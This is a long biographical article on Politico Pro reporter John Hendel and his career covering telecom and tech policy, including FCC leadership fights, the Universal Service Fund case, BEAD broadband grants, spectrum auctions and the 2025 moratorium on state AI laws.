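# John Hendel, technology and telecom reporter at Politico Pro

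## Hendel's work before Politico

John Hendel is a Washington journalist who covers telecommunications and technology policy for Politico Pro, Politico's paid subscription service with detailed coverage for people who work with policy. Prowly's *John Hendel*, an entry in a database that public relations firms use to find journalists, lists him as a tech reporter. The entry is a weak source for a biography, but the recent articles it lists fit that title. They ran on Politico's main site and cover AI in wireless networks, Republican lawmakers' reaction to a Supreme Court ruling on telecom, and the Federal Communications Commission under Brendan Carr.

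Hendel came to Politico from Communications Daily, a smaller trade newsletter that also covers technology and telecom. Before and during that job, Hendel also freelanced, writing some pieces on European privacy law and a good deal about a television thriller.

### The FCC and the newsletters that follow it

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) is a five-seat US agency that regulates telephone, broadcast, satellite and wireless services. The menu of the FCC's *Media Headlines* page lists consumer matters, enforcement, media, public safety, space, wireless and wireline (service over physical wires). Congress writes the laws that the agency applies and holds hearings where its members answer for how they apply them. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Oversight of the Federal Communications Commission* (2026) is the printed record of the hearing on December 17, 2025. Most of this is too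 technical for a general newspaper, and a company whose license or merger depends on it can't wait for one to cover it.

Warren Communications News, which publishes the trade newsletter Communications Daily, started in Washington in 1945 to cover the new medium of television. According to International Trade Today's profile *Daniel Warren*, the company's president joined the family firm in 1981 to help launch the newsletter. Communications Daily (2015) offered subscribers past articles, keyword searches and the source documents behind its stories, and listed "immediate, accurate legislative coverage" first among its selling points.

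Communications Daily's coverage is narrow, as an ordinary issue shows. The January 2 issue (Communications Daily, 2020) led with the poor prospects for new media legislation. It also covered the fate of two radio frequency bands and a request by broadcasters and the cable industry to change the FCC's rules on political files, the records that stations keep of political advertising. A separate Capitol Hill section reported that President Trump had signed a law against robocalls. Senator Brian Schatz's website hosts a copy of the issue, so at least one Senate office used it.

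Lawyers also read Communications Daily and like to be quoted in it. The law firm Wiley published a notice, *Peter Rechter Quoted by Communications Daily Regarding Congressional Regulation of the FCC* (2026), when the newsletter quoted one of its partners on Democratic plans to limit the FCC's power. Rechter said that a bill very rarely becomes law in the Congress in which it is first introduced. If so, a reporter on this beat spends much of the time following bills that will not pass soon, for readers who need to know which ones might pass.

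Selling news to the industry it covers raises a question about a newsletter's independence, which Congress's rules for press credentials partly address. The Congressional Directory's *Press Galleries* (2018) requires correspondents in the daily press galleries to be full-time, paid journalists who do no lobbying, advertising or publicity work, and requires their publications to be editorially independent of any interest group that lobbies the government. It lists Howard Buskirk of Communications Daily as a member, alongside reporters from the Associated Press and the *New York Times*. The rules keep reporters from working for the industry they cover, but they still allow a newsletter to depend on that industry's subscriptions.

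Politico, then about four years old, entered this market when it announced Politico Pro in 2010. Washingtonian's *Politico Grows Up* (2011) called Politico's manner relentless, obsessive and, above all, very specific, qualities that trade newsletters also sell. The new service put a general political newsroom in competition with specialist publishers such as Warren for many of the same readers and, in time, for reporters who already knew the subject.

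### The Atlantic and the right to be forgotten

The clearest evidence about Hendel's early career is *John Hendel*, a short author note at the magazine The Week. It says he wrote about "technology and media policy on Capitol Hill for Communications Daily" and had also published in The Atlantic, the online literary magazine The Millions, and the former comedy website Splitsider. What he wrote for The Millions and Splitsider is not established. The Atlantic published at least three of his articles within a year, all on the same question.

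That question was the "right to be forgotten", a legal power then under discussion in Europe that would let people have information about themselves taken off the internet. Hendel's *In Europe, a Right to Be Forgotten Trumps the Memory of the Internet* (2011), the first of the three, came out on February 3. A Harvard Law School reading group on the regulation of digital technology still had it on the syllabus in 2020. The day after publication, the privacy blogger who writes as Dissent (2011) quoted passages in which Hendel explained that the right would let people control, and sometimes erase, a trail of data. They could ask Google to drop chosen search results, such as an old newspaper article that put them in a bad light.

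By June, Hendel was writing about a conflict between the European Union's interest in a new right to have data removed and the United Nations' support for free expression online. The International Association of Privacy Professionals summarized this second article in *A Tale of Two Ideologies* (2011). Hendel reported a UN official's suggestion that removing data in this way would violate free expression. He left open whether the right could become a direct violation, and expected the battles "to only be beginning".

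The third article drew a rebuttal from a legal scholar. On January 22, 2012, Viviane Reding, the EU commissioner for justice, described a coming overhaul of European data law. Three days later The Atlantic published Hendel's *Why Journalists Shouldn't Fear Europe's 'Right to Be Forgotten'*, which argued that Reding had narrowed the idea. A year earlier, the proposals might have let people remove any unflattering reference to themselves, including in journalism. On Hendel's reading, the right now covered only data that people had put online themselves, not references "in media or anywhere else".

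Jeffrey Rosen, in *The Right to Be Forgotten*, an essay for the *Stanford Law Review*, replied that Hendel "seems not to have parsed" the regulation that the European Commission actually proposed. The dispute turned on a definition. The text covered personal data, and defined personal data as any information relating to a person, whoever had posted it. To show how much that took in, Rosen borrowed three cases from Peter Fleischer, Google's chief privacy counsel:

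- I post a photo and later want to delete it. Social networks already allowed this, and Rosen had no objection.
- I post a photo, a friend copies it, and I want the friend's copy gone too. Under the proposal, Rosen wrote, the default answer was almost certainly yes, even if the friend refused.
- Someone else posts something true about me and I want it removed. The proposal treated this request just like the second.

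Hendel's version of the right stops at the first case, or perhaps the second. Rosen's covers all three.

The proposal exempted data processed solely for journalistic, artistic or literary purposes, which gives Hendel's headline more support than Rosen allowed. A newspaper would have some basis for defending its own article. Rosen worried about companies such as Facebook or Google, which would have to prove that somebody else's post fell within the exemption. They faced a fine of up to two percent of their worldwide income for getting it wrong, so deleting would be the safe choice in any doubtful case. Rosen pointed to Spain, where the data protection authority had already sued Google to make it delete links to newspaper articles that were legal under Spanish law.

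Timing probably explains part of the disagreement. Hendel's article has the same date as the formal proposal and quotes Reding's account of it, so Hendel may well have written it before the text was published. Rosen noted that other press reports had also relied on Reding's speeches and were just as reassuring.

Later events supported Rosen on the narrow point. In 2014, the EU's highest court gave people an enforceable right to remove some material from internet searches, as *How right to be forgotten puts privacy and free speech on a collision course* recounts in The Conversation. That right is close to what Hendel had described in February 2011 and much wider than the January 2012 version. It is also milder than Rosen's forecast that Google might return a blank page whenever somebody objected to a post.

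### A profile for TBD

In February 2012 TBD, a local news site for Washington, published a profile of the transit planner Jarrett Walker under the byline John Hendel. The two had met for a few minutes on a downtown street corner, at K Street and Connecticut Avenue, and talked about the difficulty of running several entangled transit systems in one area. Walker linked to the profile on the public transport blog Human Transit, in a post titled *a towering presence* (2012) after Hendel's description of Walker, and recommended it as worth a quick read. Walker made one correction, that the local transit agency, WMATA, had caused only 15 minutes of Walker's 45-minute delay and that Hendel had known about the other 30 well in advance.

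The Week's author note does not mention TBD, though it ends with "and elsewhere". Only the name and the city connect the profile to the later telecom reporter. The profile is probably his, but the evidence is weaker than for the Atlantic articles.

### Communications Daily and *Homeland*

By autumn 2013, Hendel was covering Congress for Communications Daily. Hendel's start date there, earlier employment and education are unknown.

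The date of 2013 comes from recaps Hendel wrote for The Week of the Showtime CIA drama *Homeland*. He covered all twelve episodes of the third season, from the premiere in September to the finale in December. A recap summarizes and reviews an episode, usually within hours, and the summary above one of Hendel's refers to "tonight's" episode, so this was evening work on top of his job at a daily newsletter.

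The summaries above the recaps, which an editor may have written, describe an uneven season. In them, one early episode is "surprisingly muted", another offers "no reason to care", and a plot twist soon afterward makes the season more interesting but less plausible. The Week's *Homeland season finale recap* gives Hendel's own verdict at length. Iran hangs Brody with the CIA's tacit approval, and Hendel thought the death was well handled and overdue because the love story had gone stale. Hendel criticized the story's construction, asking why the season spent so much time on Brody's wife and children but never showed them hearing that he was dead, and why the new head of the CIA would promote Carrie after she had repeatedly ignored orders. Hendel still credited the finale with some elegance and with leaving the writers a clean slate.

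Only one of the articles from that autumn, *How Obama's Iran deal screwed up Homeland's third season*, touched on policy. In November 2013, the Obama administration and other governments reached an interim agreement with Iran over its nuclear program. At the time, *Homeland* was following a CIA plot to have an Iranian official killed as part of a coup. Hendel compared the show's grand scheme with diplomacy, the simpler option that real governments had just taken.

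### The move to Politico

No announcement or author note gives the date of Hendel's move from Communications Daily to Politico. The note on the December 2013 finale recap places Hendel at Communications Daily, so the move very likely came after that. It happened by June 2025 at the latest, when Politico ran Hendel's item on the telecom ruling in its live coverage of the last day of the Supreme Court's term. Hendel's earlier Politico stories on the FCC and broadband narrow the range of possible dates.

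## Reporting on the FCC, broadband and spectrum

Hendel was at Politico by October 2021, when it published his story on how slow President Biden had been to name people to run the FCC. The best free guide to his work there is the Benton Institute for Broadband & Society, a nonprofit that posts summaries of telecom news. The summaries seem to stay close to the originals. *GOP Very Excited To Be Handed An FCC Voting Majority*, a post on the technology blog Techdirt, includes a passage from the October 2021 story that matches Benton's version almost word for word.

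### Control of the FCC

The president nominates the FCC's five commissioners, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The president's party therefore normally wins contested votes 3-2. With one seat empty, the commission can split 2-2. A tied vote fails, which benefits whichever party prefers the existing rules.

In 2021 that side was the Republicans. Democrats wanted to restore the net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. The commission had repealed them during Trump's first term. A divided commission could still do work that both parties liked. Robert McDowell, a former Republican commissioner, told S&P Global that the commission had made progress against robocalls.

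Hendel's October story was about a possible Republican majority at the FCC, which would be worse for Democrats than a tie. Acting chair Jessica Rosenworcel's term had run out in mid-2020, and the law let her stay only until the 2021 session of Congress ended. The Benton Institute's *President Biden’s nomination delay could give Republicans an FCC majority* explains that if the Senate did not act by then, Republicans would outnumber Democrats 2-1 under a Democratic president.

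Benton Institute's *Biden's inaction is poised to hand GOP the majority on the FCC* details Hendel's comparison of Biden's delay in naming an FCC chair with the timing of earlier presidents. Trump named Ajit Pai as chair three days after taking office, and the commission's Republicans were rolling back net neutrality by that December. The slowest presidents before Biden, Carter and Nixon, had waited until mid-September. Bloomberg Law's *FCC Stuck in ‘Holding Pattern’ Waiting for Biden to Name Chair* (2021) also called the delay historic.

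Techdirt credited Politico with "uncharacteristic nuance and accuracy" about the hesitation over Rosenworcel. A writer at the liberal site Daily Kos complained that a Politico story on the vacancy had "a lot of tea-leaf reading" about who supported her. It isn't clear that Hendel wrote that story, and no reply from him or Politico is known. The complaint has some merit, since Hendel's own October story described lobbyists and congressional staff trading rumors. But Politico Pro's subscribers have reason to want a good guess about the next chair before the president announces one.

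On October 26, 2021, Biden chose Rosenworcel as permanent chair and nominated Gigi Sohn for the empty seat. Sohn had co-founded the advocacy group Public Knowledge and advised an earlier Democratic chair. The Senate confirmed Rosenworcel, which removed the risk of a Republican majority. Hendel reported that Republicans were lining up against Sohn, which could leave the decision to two Democratic senators, Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema. Her nomination lapsed when the session ended, and Democrats had to start again. In 2022 Hendel described a coalition of Republicans, moderate Democrats and telecom industry allies that was pressing the possible swing votes, calling Sohn an "anti-police radical" and accusing her of bias against rural America. The Benton Institute has an interest in how these stories are presented, because Sohn was one of its senior fellows.

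Sohn withdrew on March 7, 2023, after what CommLawBlog (2023) called a bitter 16-month lobbying battle. Four days earlier, Axios' *Scoop* (2023) had reported that Democratic officials feared she would never get a full Senate vote. Democrats controlled the Senate throughout, so Republicans alone could not have blocked her, and Hendel was right to look early at the Democrats whose votes were in doubt. The tie on the commission lasted until the Senate confirmed Biden's next choice, Anna Gomez, later that year.

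Trump moved much faster after winning the 2024 election, picking Brendan Carr on November 17. Carr already sat on the commission, so he could become chair without a new Senate vote. Hendel noted in his report on the choice, which Prowly lists, that Carr could take control as soon as Trump took office. Michigan Public's *Trump taps FCC's Brendan Carr to lead the agency* (2024) described Carr as a fairly conventional pro-business Republican who had recently taken up Trump's complaints about social media, technology and television companies.

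Hendel wrote about that change in *A federal agency goes full Trumpist*, probably in May or June 2025. *Trump appointee hunting for 'norm-busting fights' that could be 'transformational'*, published by the left-leaning site Raw Story, summarizes what seems to be the same feature. According to that summary, Carr began investigating NPR, PBS and Comcast almost immediately and dropped the posture of an independent regulator to embrace Trump openly. Trump had called Carr "a warrior for Free Speech" when picking him. The Nation (2025), a left-wing magazine, accused Carr of threatening broadcast licenses to intimidate news organizations. It also reported that the Senate had just confirmed Olivia Trusty, which gave Carr a Republican majority.

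At the Senate oversight hearing in December 2025, Carr conceded that the FCC was "not an independent agency, formally speaking". The word "independent" disappeared from the agency's online mission statement during the hearing, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2025). The disputes with broadcasters also grew. Carr opened an investigation of NBC's relationship with its local affiliates in July 2025, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. By September 2026 the FCC had ordered early license reviews for eight ABC-owned stations, according to Brookings' *The Trump FCC's regulatory guile* (2026). The agency's stated reason was compliance with its policy on diversity programs. Disney and ABC sued on First Amendment grounds.

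The fight over seats has since shifted from an even split to a possible one-party commission. Coats (2026), in *Senator Warns of 'Staggering' Fallout From All-GOP FCC*, reported Senator Ron Wyden's argument that if Trump fired Gomez, a commission of three Republicans would be unlawful and its license renewals and deal approvals could be void. Keys (2026), in *FCC nominee questioned over chairman's targeting of broadcasters*, reported that on November 10, 2026, senators questioned Trump's newest nominee, Danielle Thumann Severs, about Carr's investigations. Butts (2026), in *Senator Questions Carr’s Future at FCC*, quoted Senator Ben Ray Luján's guess that Carr would be gone within three or four months.

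### The Universal Service Fund

The Universal Service Fund is the FCC's largest continuing source of broadband money. Phone companies pay a percentage of their revenue from interstate and international calls into it, and nearly all of them pass the charge on to customers. The fund spends about $9 billion a year on rural networks and discounts for low-income households, schools, libraries and health care centers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Supreme Court Upholds Universal Service Fund, 6-3* (2025). Schools and libraries receive more than $2 billion of that.

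The rate is the amount the programs need divided by the revenue that companies can be charged on. If the programs need $9 billion and that revenue is $25 billion, the rate is 36 percent. If customers switch to services outside the charge and the revenue falls to $20 billion, the rate must rise to 45 percent to raise the same $9 billion. Internet service is outside the charge, although the fund now pays for much of it.

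Consumers' Research, a conservative nonprofit, argued in court that the whole arrangement violated the nondelegation doctrine, the constitutional principle that Congress may not give away its power to make law. Congress had let the FCC decide how much to collect, and the FCC had appointed a private nonprofit company to run the fund day to day.

Hendel covered the case from the first appeal. In March 2023, three judges of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the fund. The Benton summary of Hendel's story, *FCC dodges disaster as court approves handling of broadband subsidies*, says the decision "assures the delivery of billions of dollars". That was too confident, because the full court could still rehear the case. His longer story later that year was more cautious. It described the biggest crisis in the fund's 26-year history and a Congress that seemed unable to fix it.

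The full Fifth Circuit then ruled the other way, voting 9-7 on July 24, 2024, that the charge was a "misbegotten tax" (Klein, 2024, *Billions of Dollars for Ed Tech in Schools Are Now in Jeopardy*). The Supreme Court reversed the decision 6-3 on June 27, 2025. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC’s Universal Service Fund* (2025) quotes Justice Elena Kagan's conclusion that neither Congress nor the FCC had improperly transferred its authority. Community Networks' *The USF Survives Supreme Court, But Massive Challenges Remain* quotes her reasoning that the FCC appoints the private company's board, approves its budget and requires it to follow FCC rules.

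Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the three dissenters, called the FCC's power a "quintessential tax" and objected that Congress had let the agency choose the amount. HWG (2025), a law firm that represented supporters of the fund, said the ruling lets the FCC run the fund as before unless Congress changes the law.

Hendel's item that day was about Republican lawmakers who welcomed the decision, even though a conservative group brought the case and three conservative justices took its side. The fund pays for networks in rural districts, many of which elect Republicans. The ruling did not stop the decline in the revenue that supports the fund.

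### Monthly subsidies and faulty maps

Congress funded the Affordable Connectivity Program, which lowered households' monthly internet bills, with a fixed sum rather than a charge on phone bills, so the program would end when the money ran out. In 2021, when the Senate was turning an emergency pandemic subsidy into this longer program, Hendel reported that Rosenworcel was worried about cutting the monthly benefit from $50 to $30. By late 2023, more than 22 million households were using the program, and Hendel wrote that they could lose it months before the 2024 election. Democrats wanted to renew it, but Republicans worried that renewal would give Biden an achievement to promote in a campaign year. Congress did not renew the program, and it has expired.

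The government also lacked reliable data on which homes had no service. The FCC's old maps recorded coverage by census block, the smallest area the Census Bureau uses. If a provider could serve one house in a block of twenty, the map showed all twenty as covered. Around the end of 2021, Hendel reported that Washington was finally fixing the maps, but too late for more than $10 billion in pandemic relief that states and cities were already allocating to broadband. Rosenworcel had told the Senate that the maps were "not accurate", according to The Daily Wire, a conservative site that drew on the Politico story. The replacement map, released in November 2022, shows service at individual buildings. Pew Charitable Trusts' *What Is the FCC's New Broadband Map and Why Does it Matter?* (2022) also reports that the block-level maps had broadly overstated coverage.

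### BEAD, SpaceX and Evan Feinman

Better maps mattered most for BEAD, the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, which has about $42 billion to spend on internet networks. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, runs the program. NTIA gives each state a share, the state chooses companies to provide the service, and NTIA approves the final plan. Under Biden, the rules favored fiber-optic cable, which is fast but expensive to run to remote houses. Starlink, the satellite service from Elon Musk's SpaceX, needs no cable to the house, so a change in the preferred technology could send SpaceX a lot of money.

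Before the 2024 election, Hendel wrote *The DC bureaucrat who could deliver billions to Elon Musk*, about the new ties between Musk and a federal telecom official, almost certainly Carr. *The Dangerous Impacts of FCC Chairman Carr's Agenda*, a critical report by the advocacy group Free Press, cites Politico for Carr's suggestion that "close to a third" of BEAD should go to satellite service, and notes that the FCC does not run BEAD. Carr could lobby for SpaceX to receive BEAD grants but could not approve them. He had more direct power over the FCC's own rural subsidies. Under Biden, the agency had refused to give those subsidies to Starlink, a decision Carr attacked as "regulatory harassment".

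Evan Feinman, the director of BEAD, left in March 2025. On March 16, Politico published Hendel's story on Feinman's farewell email. Benton Institute's *Top broadband official exits Commerce Department with sharp Musk warning* recounts that Feinman warned colleagues the new administration was about to leave rural areas with slower, more expensive service and enrich Musk. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had promised a review that would remove any preference for fiber. The New Republic's *Outgoing Commerce Official Shreds Elon Musk’s Starlink in Final Email* credited Politico with obtaining the email. ProPublica reporter Craig Silverman also posted screenshots of it, according to Engadget's *Director of rural broadband program exits with a warning*.

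The conservative site RedState attacked Feinman rather than the reporting. Its article *Biden Rural Broadband Guru Who Accomplished Nothing Quits* (2025) called the email self-serving and said the program had connected no homes in three years. RedState was wrong that Feinman quit, since his term ended and the administration did not reappoint him. The charge of slowness is harder to dismiss. Feinman partly answered it in the email, where he urged the administration to "strip out the needless requirements" and said the Biden administration had added its rules on climate, labor and affordability for political purposes. Lutnick also blamed such rules, which he called "woke mandates", for the delays, and he and Feinman disagreed mainly over satellites.

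In Communications Daily's *BEAD at Significant Risk That Rules Changes Will Benefit SpaceX* (2025), Christopher Ali, a telecommunications professor at Penn State, called Feinman's warning about relying on Starlink important. Other experts worried about Louisiana, Nevada and Delaware, which had already chosen projects under the old rules.

Feinman was right about how the rules would change. NTIA rewrote them on June 6, 2025, and the program now allows more satellite service instead of putting fiber first, according to KFF Health News' *Rural Americans Wait After Judge Delivers Mixed Ruling on Digital Equity Dollars*. By February 9, 2026, NTIA had approved 50 of the 56 final plans from states and territories. Those approvals can't show whether rural households will get worse internet, which was the more serious part of his warning. Members of Congress complained in a June 2026 letter from Rep.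 McClain Delaney's office that states still had no guidance on using the money they had not spent on building networks.

### Airwaves at home and near airports

Radio signals on the same frequency can interfere with each other, so the government decides who may use which part of the spectrum. It auctions exclusive licenses for some bands to phone companies. It leaves other bands unlicensed, and anyone may sell devices for them that stay within power limits, but users have no protection from one another's interference. Wi-Fi routers and Bluetooth headphones use unlicensed bands.

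In *The fight for the airwaves in your house*, Hendel reported that Meta, Apple and Google had spent years pressing the government to free more unlicensed spectrum. Hendel wrote that their interest was a clue to where they expected people to connect in the future, partly inside the home. The government can't both open a band to unlicensed use and auction it for exclusive use. The companies have since gotten some of what they wanted. In 2026 the FCC described new rules that let a class of unlicensed devices in the 6 GHz band use more power and work in more places than before. The devices use geofencing, checking their location and adjusting to avoid interfering with licensed users nearby.

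In January 2022, phone companies were about to switch on 5G service in the C-band, at frequencies up to 3.98 GHz. Aircraft measure their height above the ground with radio altimeters, which work from 4.2 GHz upward. Airlines feared that older altimeters would pick up the 5G signals during landings, despite the 0.22 GHz gap. Hendel reported President Biden's statement that he had pushed the phone companies as hard as he could to wait while airlines updated their equipment.

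The FCC's *Chairman Carr Announces Plan for a Big Auction of 160 MHz* (2026) proposed selling the frequencies from 3.98 to 4.14 GHz in 2027, which would shrink the gap between phone signals and altimeters to 60 megahertz. Congress had ordered the agency to auction at least 100 megahertz, 60 fewer than it chose to sell. The FCC says it worked closely with other agencies on the plan.

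## Morning Tech and the reporting on AI policy

Hendel also contributes to Morning Tech, Politico's newsletter on technology policy. A lead author assembles each issue from short items, and colleagues supply material from their own beats. Hendel contributed to a February 2024 issue that covered both AI research and broadband subsidies. A year later, he covered a vote in which Republicans on a House committee backed a bill that would auction more spectrum and stop states from enforcing their AI laws.

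### How an issue comes together

Politico assigns Morning Tech to one named reporter at a time. Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism, published a staff memo announcing that Alex Levine of the *New York Times* would take over the newsletter from Cristiano Lima, who was moving to a Capitol Hill beat. No source describes Hendel as the lead author.

The issue for February 6, 2024, Mallory Culhane's *House Science subcommittees dive into AI, science innovation*, is typical. It was published at 5:45 a.m. and was written "With help from John Hendel, Alfred Ng and Mohar Chatterjee". Culhane began with a few lines about watching *The Bachelor* and listed the day's hearings and speeches. Short items on Congress, the White House, the courts and lobbying followed, and after them one-sentence links, job changes and more events. Senator John Hickenlooper's website hosts a copy, probably because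 one item describes his proposals for AI.

The first long item was about a House hearing that morning on federal support for AI research. Culhane had copies of prepared remarks, so subscribers could read what the subcommittee chair and a witness planned to say. The chair, Mike Collins, would argue that the cost of computing power had widened the gap between large tech companies and academic researchers. A new federal pilot program gave researchers access to computing and data. A White House task force had put the cost of the full program at $2.6 billion over six years, but Congress had not yet provided the money.

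The next item was about the Affordable Connectivity Program, which was due to run out of money that spring. The White House had called reporters together the day before to build public pressure to save it. Lawmakers were considering a $7 billion rescue, and some wanted to pay for part of it with spectrum auctions. There was also talk of moving the program into the Universal Service Fund and making broadband providers or tech companies pay into that fund.

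Morning Tech did not credit individual items in that issue, but Hendel probably supplied this one. It was on his beat, and it linked to Politico Pro stories from 2023 on the same two funds, which he was covering then. Hendel has no confirmed earlier credit in Morning Tech.

A place on the newsletter's staff list is weaker evidence of a contribution than a credit. A later issue, Gabby Miller's *For Saudi Arabia, data centers are the new oil* (November 20, 2025), thanks five colleagues, but not Hendel. His name appears only at the bottom, in the list of contacts for tips and beside a link to his X account. The issue reported that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips to each of two companies, one Saudi and one Emirati, but nothing connects Hendel to that item.

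In the same issue, a project of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech lobbying group, ran advertisements urging Congress to reject a bill on app stores. The industry that Morning Tech covers therefore pays it for advertising as well as subscriptions. The advertisements were clearly labeled, and there is no sign that the sponsor influenced the news items.

### One vote on spectrum and AI

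In spring 2025, Republicans were writing a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need in practice. The House Energy and Commerce Committee had to find $880 billion in savings over ten years. It divided the work into energy, environment, health and communications, according to the IAPP's *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules*. The AI proposals went into the communications part, where reporters following the spectrum auctions encountered them.

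The bill included spectrum because auctions raise money. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subtitle C—Communications* (2025) directed the FCC and NTIA to find at least 600 megahertz for exclusive commercial licenses within two years. That is nearly four times the amount in the C-band auction the FCC has planned for 2027. The bill also renewed the FCC's auction authority for ten years (Axios, 2025). Casper's *House Commerce Advances $88 Billion Spectrum Auction Plan, Turning Back Amendments* (2025) put the expected revenue at $88 billion. Republicans wanted the revenue to offset part of the cost of Trump's tax cuts, according to Bloomberg Government's *GOP Approves Spectrum Sales, AI Spending in Trump Tax Bill* (2025).

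Section 43201 of the same text contained the AI moratorium, which would have stopped states and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems. The committee's chair, Brett Guthrie, had released the text only on the Sunday before the vote, according to Hendrix (2025), in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*. The committee met on Tuesday, May 13, and approved the communications part 29 to 24 at nearly 1 a.m. on Wednesday.

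Hendel covered the vote in *E&C Republicans clear sweeping tech plans in party-line vote*. According to its summary line, which Prowly reproduces, Democrats offered "different ideas on spectrum reauthorization" and tried to remove the AI moratorium, but all their attempts failed. Casper reported that some of their amendments would have spent auction revenue on making broadband affordable and on public safety. S&P Global noted that spectrum and AI had both been areas of bipartisan agreement before this meeting.

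Guthrie justified putting the moratorium in a budget bill by pointing to another provision, which gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize its computer systems with commercial AI. He said the project needed protection from state laws, which could "jeopardize our technological leadership". The IAPP took the quotation from Politico without naming the reporter, but it may come from Hendel's story.

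The connection was weak, since a state law on hiring software would do little to stop the Commerce Department from upgrading its computers. But the moratorium needed some link to the budget because the Senate's Byrd rule lets senators strike provisions from a reconciliation bill if their effect on federal spending or revenue is merely incidental. The National Conference of State Legislatures, which represents both Republican-led and Democratic-led legislatures, argued that the moratorium broke this rule.

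### The case for and against a moratorium

Supporters wanted to spare companies from following 50 different sets of rules. Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, told the IAPP that differing state privacy laws were manageable because they shared many concepts, but that AI bills might not converge in the same way. He counted more than 1,000 proposals in six months. Guthrie called for a federal standard to keep the United States ahead of China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Guthrie Promotes National AI Standard, Supports Moratorium* (2025).

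Rossen's figure overstates the problem because it counts bills rather than enacted laws. Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025) noted that few states had passed comprehensive AI laws. The concern about conflicting rules was still reasonable. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, had signed one of those laws but supported a moratorium to give Congress time to write a national one.

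Opponents objected that Congress had no national law ready. The moratorium would have removed state protections at once and left people waiting for a replacement, perhaps for the full ten years. Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative in Texas, said Congress had long struggled to pass anything this technical. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025), 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general were among the critics, so the party-line vote in the House committee was a poor guide to opinion in the states.

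The moratorium's exact scope was unclear. Steve Elkins, who wrote Minnesota's privacy law, thought it would suspend the law's rules on profiling consumers, even though those rules never mention artificial intelligence. Collin Walke, a lawyer and former Oklahoma legislator, doubted that it would affect state privacy laws. Companies might have had to wait for courts to settle the question, which would have undercut the certainty the moratorium was supposed to provide.

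The opponents had the stronger case on this proposal. Guthrie wanted a national standard, but the moratorium didn't contain one or set a deadline for Congress to write one.

### $500 million or $42 billion

The full House approved the ten-year moratorium later in May. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, replaced the outright ban with a condition on money from BEAD, the broadband grant program. Stephanie Weiner, a former chief counsel at NTIA, explained in *Senate May Force States to Choose Between AI Oversight and Universal Broadband* (2025) that this was partly meant to satisfy the Senate's budget rules. The change tied the AI fight to a program that Hendel had covered for years.

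Cruz's text, released on June 5, added $500 million to BEAD and required any state that wanted a share to pause its AI rules. Cruz said the condition applied only to the new money, but Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said it could also apply to the program's existing $42.45 billion.

NTIA had already obligated (legally committed) the original money to the states. The new text would let NTIA cancel those commitments. In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, Cantwell argued that the AI condition would apply to the money when NTIA committed it again.

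A state due two percent of both sums would get $10 million of the new money and $849 million of the old. On Cruz's reading, the state could turn down the $10 million and keep enforcing its AI laws. On Cantwell's, NTIA could also take back the $849 million, a loss few states could risk. The new money was 1.2 percent of the old, so almost all the pressure on states came from the disputed threat to the old money.

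Bullock and Arnold (2025) report in *The AI Moratorium* that the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on whether provisions meet the budget rules, first let the measure through. The IAPP, again crediting Politico without naming a reporter, reported that the parliamentarian then asked the committee to clarify which money was at stake. According to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, a later draft fixed nearly all of the problems with the existing grants, though the center still worried about one phrase. Cantwell's warning was therefore much less fair for the later draft than for the earlier text, where it was justified.

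Even some people who wanted a moratorium disliked this version. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics welcomed a pause on state AI laws in *Commerce Committee Should Be Wary of Tying State AI-Law Moratorium to BEAD Funding* (2025), but warned that tying it to broadband funding could harm innovation in both fields. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who had opposed the House version, also opposed the new one, according to ArcaMax.

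A compromise to shorten the pause to five years also failed. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had supported the moratorium but turned against it, saying Congress should first pass its own protections for children and privacy. Tennessee already had a law protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices. Before dawn on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99-1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. It passed the rest of the bill, including the spectrum auctions, later that day.

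Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, called the vote a clear rejection of the moratorium. The vote did reject the text, but the count overstates opposition to the idea, because at most one of the measure's supporters can have voted to keep it. Politico's *Trump and Big Tech lose in the latest jockeying over AI regulation* reported that Cruz had threatened to bring the moratorium back. The excerpt of that story on a California state senator's website has no byline, so Hendel's confirmed reporting on the moratorium is limited to the story about the House committee vote.

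### The FCC's part in later attempts

The FCC held its July meeting three weeks after the Senate vote. Carr told reporters afterward that "it's possible" the agency could override some state AI laws, according to PYMNTS (2025). PYMNTS credited Politico for its account. Hendel covers events like FCC meetings, but PYMNTS didn't say who wrote the Politico story.

Carr relied on Section 253 of the Communications Act, which stops states from blocking companies that want to offer telecom service, and Section 332, which deals with the regulation of mobile services. In Communications Daily's *FCC Could Likely Do Little to Curb State Regulation of AI* (2025), an analyst named Levin objected that no state AI law seemed to block companies from offering telecom service or even concern the regulation of mobile services. For example, a law requiring an employer to check its hiring software for bias doesn't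 stop a company from offering phone service. According to Route Fifty, the Congressional Research Service had also found that the FCC can override state rules only for services it has the power to regulate.

In September 2025 the FCC opened an inquiry into state and local rules that slow the building of wired networks, and asked whether it should eventually look at AI laws in the same way. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, opposed the idea, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026).

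Trump wanted Congress to try again, this time in the annual defense bill. Politico also obtained a draft executive order that would have set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. The draft brought back the broadband condition by restricting federal broadband funds for states with strict AI rules. The order would also have required the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state laws. Miller credited Brendan Bordelon and Christine Mui with getting the draft, and Benjamin Guggenheim with reporting on the defense bill.

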